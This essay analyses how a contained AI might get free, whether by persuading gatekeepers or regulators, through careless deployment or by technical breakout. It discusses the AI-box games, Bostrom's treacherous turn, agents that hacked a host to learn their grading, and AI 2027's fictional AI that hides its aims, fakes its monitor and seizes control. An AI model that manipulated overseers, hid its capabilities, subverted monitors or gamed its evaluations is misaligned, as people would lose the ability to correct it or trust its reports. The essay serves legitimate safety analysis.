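# Could a contained AI get free by persuading regulators, or would careless people let it out?

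## What it means to contain an AI, and how people can undo it

Containing an AI means restricting what it can reach and what it can do. The restriction can be physical, such as a missing network cable, or legal, such as a statute. Its purpose is to prevent serious harm from faults in the system, from people misusing it, or from the system working towards something its makers never intended. Early writing on containment mostly concerned hypothetical machines much cleverer than people. The same questions now come up in ordinary offices, where someone has to decide whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) may send email, spend money or run code on the company's servers.

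People impose these restrictions and can remove them. An AI might persuade someone to do so, or someone might do it unprompted, out of haste or misplaced confidence. Writers on AI safety disagree about which is more worrying, and some expect the law to keep AI away from the most dangerous places in either case.

### Restrictions and the people who can lift them

Researchers define "containment" differently. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use "confinement" for measures built into the AI system itself, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions, while "containment" also covers what the rest of society does. The wider meaning suits a question about regulators, because laws are outside the AI system. But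 in Barrett and Baum's model, containment fails only when a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. In the everyday sense, a contained AI is any AI system whose access to people, networks, tools or critical systems someone has deliberately restricted, and its containment can fail in much smaller ways.

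The most tangible restrictions are physical and network barriers. An air gap leaves the AI's computer with no connection to any outside network. A sandbox is software that lets a program use only certain files and devices. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) surveyed such mechanisms as ways to test artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most kinds of task) and judged that none of them was enough alone. An air gap, for instance, does not stop an AI from tampering with the records of its own test. The gatekeepers, meaning the people able to lift these barriers, are the engineers and operators who run the machines. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may breach a barrier by creating unintended connections while working around a technical problem.

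Limits on communication restrict who may talk with the AI and what it may say back. The classic case is an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions. A stricter version could only pick from a few multiple-choice answers, which Babcock and colleagues class as heavy containment because it would make the system much less useful. Light containment, such as an off switch within easy reach, takes developers about as much effort as adopting a software library, and medium containment involves noticeable compromises. Operators apply these limits day to day, but the gatekeepers who matter are usually the project's leaders, who set the policy. Because heavy containment makes the system less useful, they have a continuing reason to relax it.

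Company rules determine which tasks an AI may do and with what authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, from permissions, the actions it has authority to take. An AI may be able to open and read a social media site but have no permission to post. The study recommends least privilege, the security principle of granting only what the task requires. Managers and security staff can widen these grants, and the board can overrule both. Every deployer, any person or organisation that puts the AI to use, has its own gatekeepers.

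Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which include obligations for developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. A regulator can weaken such a law by reading it narrowly, granting exemptions or declining to enforce it, and a legislature can repeal it.

A law restricts an AI only by restricting the people who build and deploy it. After a law is repealed, a company must still decide to use its new freedom, and an engineer must carry out that decision, before the AI gains something like a network connection. An AI that persuaded a regulator would therefore still need someone else to act, whereas one that persuaded the right operator might need nobody else. But the regulator's decision has far greater reach, because it frees every deployer under that law at once, including the careless ones.

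Many of the restrictions that matter most concern safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or cause great damage. Air traffic control is one, because an error can make two aircraft collide. A nuclear power plant is another, because a failure of its cooling or controls can release radioactive material. Legislators more often speak of critical infrastructure. A US statute that Stix and colleagues quote covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Many systems fit both descriptions, but a payments network is vital to a country even if its failure injures nobody, and a single faulty radiotherapy machine can kill a patient without affecting the national economy.

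An AI can also work near a safety-critical system without having any power over it. Stix and colleagues compare an AI that only scans and transliterates archive documents for a military with one in active use in a targeting system. Both work in the same environment, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, the risk depends on how critical the surrounding system is, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it is permitted to take.

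### Persuasion, careless deployment and technical breakout

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read scans and keeps it off the network that controls the drug pumps. The AI's reports might convince the chief physician that letting it adjust doses directly would save lives, and the physician might order the connection. This would be persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Alternatively, a technician might join the two networks to finish an installation on time, without any request from the AI. This would be careless deployment, which means giving an AI access or authority without adequate testing, limits or supervision. Or the AI might find a flaw in software connected to both networks and use it to reach the pumps. This would be a technical breakout, in which no person lifts the restriction.

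Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, divides the subject differently. He groups persuasion with technical breakout as "escape", because the AI is active in both, and separates them from voluntary release. People might release an AI for profit, because they believe confining it is wrong, because they are confident it is safe, or in desperation, as when someone close to death hopes the AI will save them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds criminal and terrorist motives. "Careless" is a poor description of some of these people, since the dying person, for example, may have weighed the danger carefully and accepted it. But they all give the AI access without adequate limits, so when the question is how an AI gets out, their acts belong with careless deployment.

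Sotala also describes an AI that never leaves its box and ends up in control anyway. It only gives advice, but the advice has been right for so long that nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Every formal restriction still stands, but people no longer supervise the AI. This is closest to careless deployment, though persuasion also plays a part, because people trust the AI on its record.

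Persuasion can be honest. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. They note that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. An AI that gave a regulator accurate evidence that a rule was causing deaths would be persuading without manipulating, because it would neither deceive the regulator nor bypass their judgement. The regulator might be right to change the rule. A gatekeeper's change of mind is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, that something has gone wrong. It also matters whether the AI's evidence was true and whether the gatekeeper could check it.

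It also matters whose aim the persuasion serves. When a company has an AI draft letters asking a regulator for looser limits, the persuasion is human-directed because it serves the company's interest. An AI might instead argue for its own release in pursuit of something nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues call an AI misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. An "aim" in this sense is a pattern in what the system does, and doesn't imply consciousness or feelings. Some cases fall in between. For example, an agent whose operator's employer wants a report finished by Friday might press the operator for wider access to meet the deadline, although nobody chose that method.

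The company's letter and the AI's own plea are easy to confuse in argument because both can end with the same rule repealed. We can infer little about whether an AI would lobby for itself from evidence that lobbyists use AI well. Evidence that people can be persuaded doesn't settle the matter either. In the role-playing experiments that Babcock and colleagues cite, a human played the AI that persuaded a person playing its gatekeeper to let it out.

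### Combining the routes in a fault tree

Fault trees are a standard way for safety engineers to analyze a failure with several possible causes. A fault tree is a diagram with the failure at the top and the events that could cause it branching out below. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to the study of a missile launch control system in 1961. Logic gates join the branches. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen to cause the failure, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

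Barrett and Baum applied the method to superintelligence. In their tree, containment fails if the developers never used any or if the AI escaped it, and an OR gate joins these two possibilities. They list persuading or tricking the gatekeepers as one means of escape. The same kind of gate can join persuasion, careless deployment and technical breakout in a tree with "the AI gets out" at the top.

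Call the yearly chances of the three routes *a*, *b* and *c*. It is easiest to start with the chance that the AI stays in. It escapes persuasion's route with probability 1 − *a*, and likewise for the others, so if the routes are independent the chance that none of them opens is the product of the three. The chance that at least one opens is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they considered many of the quantities highly uncertain. The following figures are invented, only to show how the arithmetic works. If the AI's yearly chance of getting out is 2% through persuasion, 10% through careless deployment and 3% through technical breakout, its chance of staying contained for the year is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 85.6%. Its chance of getting out is therefore about 14.4%.

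| Change to the example | Yearly chance that the AI gets out |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Remove persuasion entirely | 12.7% |
| Remove technical breakout entirely | 11.8% |
| Halve careless deployment, to 5% | 9.7% |
| Remove careless deployment entirely | 4.9% |

With these numbers, eliminating the risk from persuasion would help less than halving the risk from carelessness. If the same chances held every year for a decade, the AI would have a 79% chance of getting out at some point. Removing persuasion would lower that to 74%, and removing carelessness would lower it to 40%. These figures aren't evidence about which danger is greater in the real world, and swapping the ones for persuasion and carelessness would reverse the advice. But the example shows that an AI could be able to persuade its way out without persuasion being the main danger. Establishing that it is the main danger also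 requires evidence about how likely the AI is to escape by other routes.

The formula assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that one opening doesn't change the chance that another will. This assumption has fairly little effect on the total. Adding the three chances gives 15%, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) notes that a plain sum never understates the result of an OR gate. At the other extreme, if persuasion and breakout happened only in years when carelessness did too, the total would be 10%. If the three individual chances are right, the total is between 10% and 15%.

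Dependence matters much more when deciding what to fix, because one route may make another more likely. An engineer's careless network connection can give an AI the opening it needs for a technical breakout, and carelessly granting access to thousands of users gives it that many more people to persuade. Persuasion can also lead to apparent carelessness. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions, which would look like ordinary carelessness from outside. Suppose that 3 of the 10 percentage points for careless deployment arose because the AI's own reassurances had made staff less cautious. Removing persuasion would then also cut the figure for carelessness to 7%, and the total would fall to 9.8% instead of 12.7%.

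Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step in a chain of events reduces the risk from that chain, but that any claim about overall risk must also consider alternative chains and weaknesses that several chains share. They also argue that each step needs its own evidence. An AI that got out would cause a disaster only if it then used its new access to do harm and people failed to stop it.

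Fault trees have an older limitation that matters for gatekeepers. The ground rules that NASA collected from past analyses include one against modelling "human errors of commission", in which a person takes an action nobody foresaw, because analysts would have had to consider an almost unlimited range of actions. An operator who plugs in a cable to save an hour can make this kind of error, and so can an official who grants an exemption after a convincing conversation. Fault trees work best for parts such as valves and relays, which have failure records, but the chances hardest to estimate for a contained AI depend on people.

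## The view that regulation will keep AI out of critical systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to be most careful where mistakes would do the most harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will enter highly consequential work slowly, partly because of regulation. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that it will spread much as earlier tools did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome and don't try to put probabilities on it.

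### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

The argument separates the invention of a technology from its application and adoption. Invention means developing new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the product, and diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

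Narayanan and Kapoor think new technology can't spread suddenly, even though inventions can arrive suddenly, because people have to change their habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line.

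The need for safety also slows adoption. Developers improve a product by using it, collecting data on how it performs and revising it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could do this in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of real driving only as far as was safe. On this account, a better model brings an AI no closer to running a hospital's drug pumps until somebody has built a dosing product, shown that it works and convinced a hospital to install it, and a gatekeeper can refuse at each of these steps.

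As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier work *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes. These include predicting who will commit a crime and which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of the tools use decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods are rare, and none of the tools uses transformers, the design behind today's language models.

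One reason for the lag is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its input variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting cases that doctors had already spotted.

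The Epic case is good evidence that complex models are hard to validate, but weaker evidence that caution keeps them out of hospitals, because hospitals were using this one when its faults were discovered.

The list of 50 tools has a different weakness. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, dismisses the list as outdated. It says the list reflects the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy and install a specialised predictor before anybody could use it. A doctor can now open a general chatbot without asking permission, and the group thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace.

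### What regulators and markets have done so far

Regulation causes much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. They even find the complaint that such rules are too onerous credible. They say governments "can and must" regulate AI when it enters a new high-stakes area. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, and which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. But the algorithms were already trading before the new rules came.

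They also expect competition to punish careless companies, provided regulators make those companies bear the cost of their accidents. Without regulation, American steamboat operators and meatpackers competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore the consequences. Competition has worked better in self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and deploys conservatively, had the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, often accused of using its customers as beta testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was not yet clear how it would fare.

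Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this difference in success. Four companies are too few to establish that, but Cruise is an example of how it can happen. It fell behind Waymo in large part because a regulator took away its licence. This is better evidence for the effectiveness of regulators who can stop a company from operating than for that of unregulated markets.

Social media is a counterexample, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Companies arguably neglected safety when designing the AI algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace the harm from a car crash to a product, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Road safety standards have also had more than a century to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social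 media.

A contained AI could be used in some roles where harm is easy to trace and in others where it is not. A machine that gives a patient the wrong dose leaves an injury and a record. If an AI advises an agency on which safety rules to relax, any harm may come years later and have many other causes. Experience with self-driving cars gives little reason to expect early correction in such cases.

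### Power matters more than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence, which is hard to define and doesn't fit on a single scale. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps. Growing capability gives an AI system more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. According to the essay, those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable AI from becoming powerful, so they try to prevent the second step through alignment, which aims to ensure that even a powerful AI doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities will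 probably keep increasing indefinitely, but a system that could run a power grid has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. They would use access restrictions and ordinary engineering safeguards, such as audits and monitoring, to keep AI systems from gaining that kind of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations naturally give a system more access only after it has proved reliable. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. One objection is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem, since defenders can use AI too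 and can examine the system's internals.

An AI that can talk to a gatekeeper is a problem for this strategy because it already has one way to turn capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they say control will be much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

### The predicted limit on persuasion

They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They predict the same for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to that limit. They allow that AI could gain a small advantage from minor human weaknesses, since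 a machine might win an argument simply by being more patient.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that persuasion experiments don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act if the subjects lose little or nothing by being persuaded. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tested how well language models could persuade people. In some of the tests, subjects only had to say at the end of the conversation whether they believed a claim. In others, they had to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the researchers with acknowledging this limitation.

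The criticism is fair, but the words "against their own self-interest" also narrow the prediction. It clearly covers an operator who would be sacked for opening a connection. But a company board that widens an AI's access because it expects higher profits is acting in its own interest, and an official who grants an exemption may risk very little personally. The prediction could be correct and the board or the official could still be persuaded to loosen restrictions. Human lobbyists sometimes get rules changed, so an AI that was only as persuasive as trained humans might too.

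The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". The group doubts that a single human level exists. Someone in a large city usually outdoes the most talented person in a village, and someone elsewhere in the world outdoes them both. A villager who had never left home could hardly have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. Better methods also raise the highest level people can reach. The reply suggests that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Philip Tetlock's research later identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and teams using statistical tools then improved on individuals. Evolution on the African savanna also did not select people for the greatest possible skill at such tasks.

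This is a strong objection to treating the best human persuaders as a natural limit, though neither side has measured where the limit is. The objection doesn't show how much better a machine could be, and the historical detail is about forecasting, where the correct answer eventually becomes known. It also barely addresses the point about self-interest. Jobs and Reagan were very good at persuading people, but that doesn't show how often a listener will knowingly accept a serious personal loss.

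The AI Futures Project also expects that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome bottlenecks, including regulation, for instance by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". Humans would be directing this persuasion, and it would remove some of the rules that keep adoption slow. The strength of those rules therefore depends partly on how persuasive AI is.

### What the argument leaves out, and how it has fared in 2026

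Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which countries did not race to develop as they did nuclear weapons, partly because an accident harms the country that allowed it. They don't make this reassuring argument about weapons, which are among the most dangerous systems an AI could reach. In its reply, the AI Futures Project mentions $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies.

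They have since narrowed the argument from slow adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), explains that the argument was meant to cover only economic effects, not misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Against misuse, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

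In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about the government that would have to do much of this work. They describe US policymaking as hampered by decades of added procedure and veto points, and they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and auditing. Existing regulators can keep supervising medical devices without a new statute, and veto points can also make old protections harder to repeal. But gridlock makes prompt new rules less likely when AI enters a new area, and it tempts presidents to act alone.

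In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan judged the framework correct unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems that build their own improved successors. His team had compared models released over roughly 24 months by three leading companies and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The distinction between the two matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, or might fail unpredictably on any task. He argued that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, automated and used in a high-stakes setting all at once.

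These measurements give deployers a good reason to wait, but some don't wait. Narayanan himself said that many companies rushed to automate their business processes and are now discovering the problems, including agents that delete production data. He also said that regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's AI, in many cases for good reasons, and "will need to be modified" to allow adoption. On this view, the law delays AI's entry into critical work, perhaps for decades, and gatekeepers then deliberately relax it as evidence builds that AI is reliable, so the protection depends on how well they judge that evidence.

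*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The agents broke out by technical means, so the incident is not evidence about whether an AI could persuade a regulator. But it does count against one premise of the original essay, that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, because the agents did their damage while their developer was still testing them. Rules for hospitals, aircraft and cars do not cover that stage.

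## The view that a contained AI could persuade people to free it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gatekeepers to hand power to AI slowly and for good reasons. According to an older argument, the gatekeeper is the weakest part of an AI's containment. Somebody must be able to let the AI out, and an AI much cleverer than that person might persuade them to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, began testing this idea in 2002 with a two-person game. Other writers have since extended the argument from a single operator to companies, armies and governments.

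### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky designed the game for people who said they could always just refuse to let an AI out. Two players talk by private text chat for at least two hours. One plays a smarter-than-human AI and the other plays its gatekeeper, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and promised to pay him $10 if he held out, but Russell let him out. In July he played David McFadzean for $20, and McFadzean also let him out.

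He wrote the full rules only after the second game, though he says he had already kept to the limits they place on the AI player. The AI player may not offer real money, make real threats or win by a trick, so a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose has not lost. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character or refusing without a reason. Other rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that it has supplied one and decide what any test of the cure shows. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult real friends or a committee.

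In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he accepted some of these offers after checking that the players could afford to lose. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

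Other people have had mixed results too. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. He got out in many of them but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, called winning as the AI "ridiculously easy" and reported one victory in that role and one as gatekeeper. Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bids from new challengers and lost both games. One of these games lasted two and a half hours, and the fee was $300, plus $750 if the AI player won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game in which the gatekeeper gave in.

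The games are good evidence against relying on a gatekeeper's resolve. In the early ones, Yudkowsky played people who said they couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds, and he changed their minds in an evening. Babcock and colleagues conclude that an untrusted AI beyond some level of intelligence shouldn't hold two-way conversations, and that at a higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care.

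But a human played the AI every time, so we can't infer from the results how persuasive any actual AI is. There were also few players, and most volunteered because the game interested them. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

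The secrecy rule makes the results even harder to interpret. Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent, because Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted. So nobody else can check whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might give in to an argument about what would make the result interesting, which wouldn't work on an engineer guarding a real machine. The engineer would also have far more than $20 to lose. On the other hand, a real AI would have more than two hours, and it could offer the engineer real benefits, which the game's rules forbid.

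*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a real case from 2022, in which Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient. The paper describes the system as having persuaded him "inadvertently". An employee can therefore come to believe something momentous about an AI without anyone, including the AI, trying to convince him. Lemoine went public with his belief, but he did not free LaMDA.

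### From one gatekeeper to a committee

Yudkowsky suggested several harder versions of the game that he had no time to run. In one, the AI player has to persuade all or most of a committee. In another, any member can physically release the AI but has the right to do so only when they all agree, and the AI can talk to each of them in secret. These versions are closer to how institutions work, and the decision rule makes an enormous difference. Suppose five people guard an AI, and it has the same independent chance of persuading each of them:

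| Number who must agree before the AI gets out | Chance of release if it persuades each person with probability 60% | Chance of release if it persuades each person with probability 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99% | 83% |
| At least three | 68% | 16% |
| All five | 8% | 0.2% |

The percentages are illustrative, although 60% happens to match Yudkowsky's record. A company with five engineers who can each open a network connection is in the top row, whatever its board has decided. A board or legislature that votes by majority is in the middle row. Majority voting is safer than a lone gatekeeper against a weak persuader but slightly less safe against a strong one.

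Real committee members aren't independent. They read the same reports, so one misleading document could win over all of them at once. They also talk to each other, and a member who receives a suspicious offer can warn the rest.

### Bostrom on social manipulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from persuading an AI's operator to persuading states. He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which combines psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. It would let a boxed AI persuade its gatekeepers to release it, recruit human supporters, and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group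 guide to the book.

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI first improves its own intelligence and then prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become and pretending to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, or hack its way out. Once connected, it can persuade people to act as its "legs and hands". Bostrom thinks a text-only channel would make manipulation slightly harder, since it rules out emotive images and sound, but he doesn't consider it safe.

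He also does not think an AI can safely earn its freedom through good behaviour, which Narayanan and Kapoor would allow. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. If he is right, an AI could use a good record to persuade its gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper who insists on one is still vulnerable.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant facing a mouse. His objection is strong against the claim that an AI could be more skilled than all of civilisation combined, but weaker against the modest claim that it could out-argue a particular official. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026)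 reports that AI already beats expert human persuaders in typed conversation.

### The argument about regulators

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project calls AI's ability to influence regulation a potential "feedback loop". This influence could build up over many conversations, without any single one freeing an AI. As officials use AI more, its advice affects more of the rules they write. If it advises them to loosen rules on AI, AI becomes easier to use in government and elsewhere, and officials rely on it still more.

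A feedback loop can die out on its own. If each loosening of the rules leads, through greater use, to a further loosening half as large, the total effect approaches twice the original change. If each further loosening is nine tenths as large, the total approaches ten times the original. The process needs outside intervention to stop only if each round is at least as large as the one before. An accident or a scandal could also give officials a reason to tighten the rules. The AI Futures Project doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

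Its evidence is mainly about AI's access to government. In a survey it cites, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites press reports that the Trump administration might have used a chatbot to work out its 2025 tariffs. The reports were based on the rates' resemblance to those suggested by four popular models, and the government denied them. Many of the surveyed employees may have used AI only to draft emails, and neither example involves an AI pursuing looser rules for itself. But they do suggest that an AI with that aim could reach people in government without having to break in.

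### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed version of the argument is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. They based it on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and called it their best guess. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for such events when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They consider the scenario much more speculative after 2026.

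The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI researcher Agent-4 has developed aims of its own. Safety staff find signs that it is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. The US government responds by creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. From there the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the restrictions fall one after another:

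| Date in the scenario | Who accepts what | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, since the evidence against it is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind | The proposed halt to its use |
| November 2027 | The Committee accepts that its successor, Agent-5, deserves more trust | Limits on its work in areas such as power plants, lobbying and military research |
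| November 2027 | The President accepts that America is winning and should not stop | A possible treaty with China to pause development |
| December 2027 | Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress come to rely on Agent-5's advice | Its separation from the people who govern |
| 2028 | The authorities accept a safety case, a structured argument that Agent-5 will refuse malicious requests | The restriction on public release |
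| 2028 | US commanders accept that China is building terrifying weapons | The requirement to keep humans in the loop in military systems |
| 2028 | Both governments accept that they must build up their forces faster | Ordinary regulation inside special economic zones |
| 2029 | Both governments accept a jointly designed AI as a guarantee of peace | The separation between the two countries' AIs |
| 2030 | Governments allow the robot economy to expand into areas people had kept for themselves | The last limits on where it can build |

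A few months after this last permission, the AI kills almost everyone.

People make the decisive arguments at two of these steps. Less worried researchers and executives win the first vote, and OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of a treaty. Agent-4 helps them mainly by concealing what it is doing. OpenBrain had also carelessly put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The scenario therefore combines persuasion and careless deployment with some technical subversion of the monitoring system.

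The plot of *AI 2027* depends more on Agent-5's control of the evidence than on its eloquence. *AI 2027* says that it isn't claiming a superintelligence can convince anyone of anything, and that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". But Agent-5 has an advantage that no lobbyist has, because it largely designed the system that monitors it. A footnote explains that the evidence Agent-5 gives the Committee includes a faked tool that reports Agent-5's thoughts to be harmless.

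On this view, a technical breakout is possible but not the most likely course. People would probably notice an AI escaping from the data centre, but would keep giving more responsibility to one that seemed trustworthy.

Safety regulators play a small part in the scenario. In 2028 new medicines are still moving "excruciatingly" slowly through the Food and Drug Administration, even with a superintelligence advising the government. Political leaders create zones where red tape doesn't apply, and the AI expands there without anyone persuading the agency to drop its rules. If the scenario is a guide, the most important gatekeepers are the people who can exempt a project from a regulator's authority.

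In the other ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and cuts the link between copies of Agent-4. When the researchers question the copies separately, their stories conflict, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. The endings differ because two members change their votes. Both endings are invented, so neither is evidence of how likely that outcome is.

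### What the argument has to assume

Whether the gatekeeper is one operator or a whole government, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI has an aim that greater freedom would serve.
2. It can communicate with people who are able to lift its restrictions, directly or through others.
3. It is persuasive enough to change their decisions.
4. No rival, critic or other AI makes an effective case against it.

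The argument works only if all four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41%.

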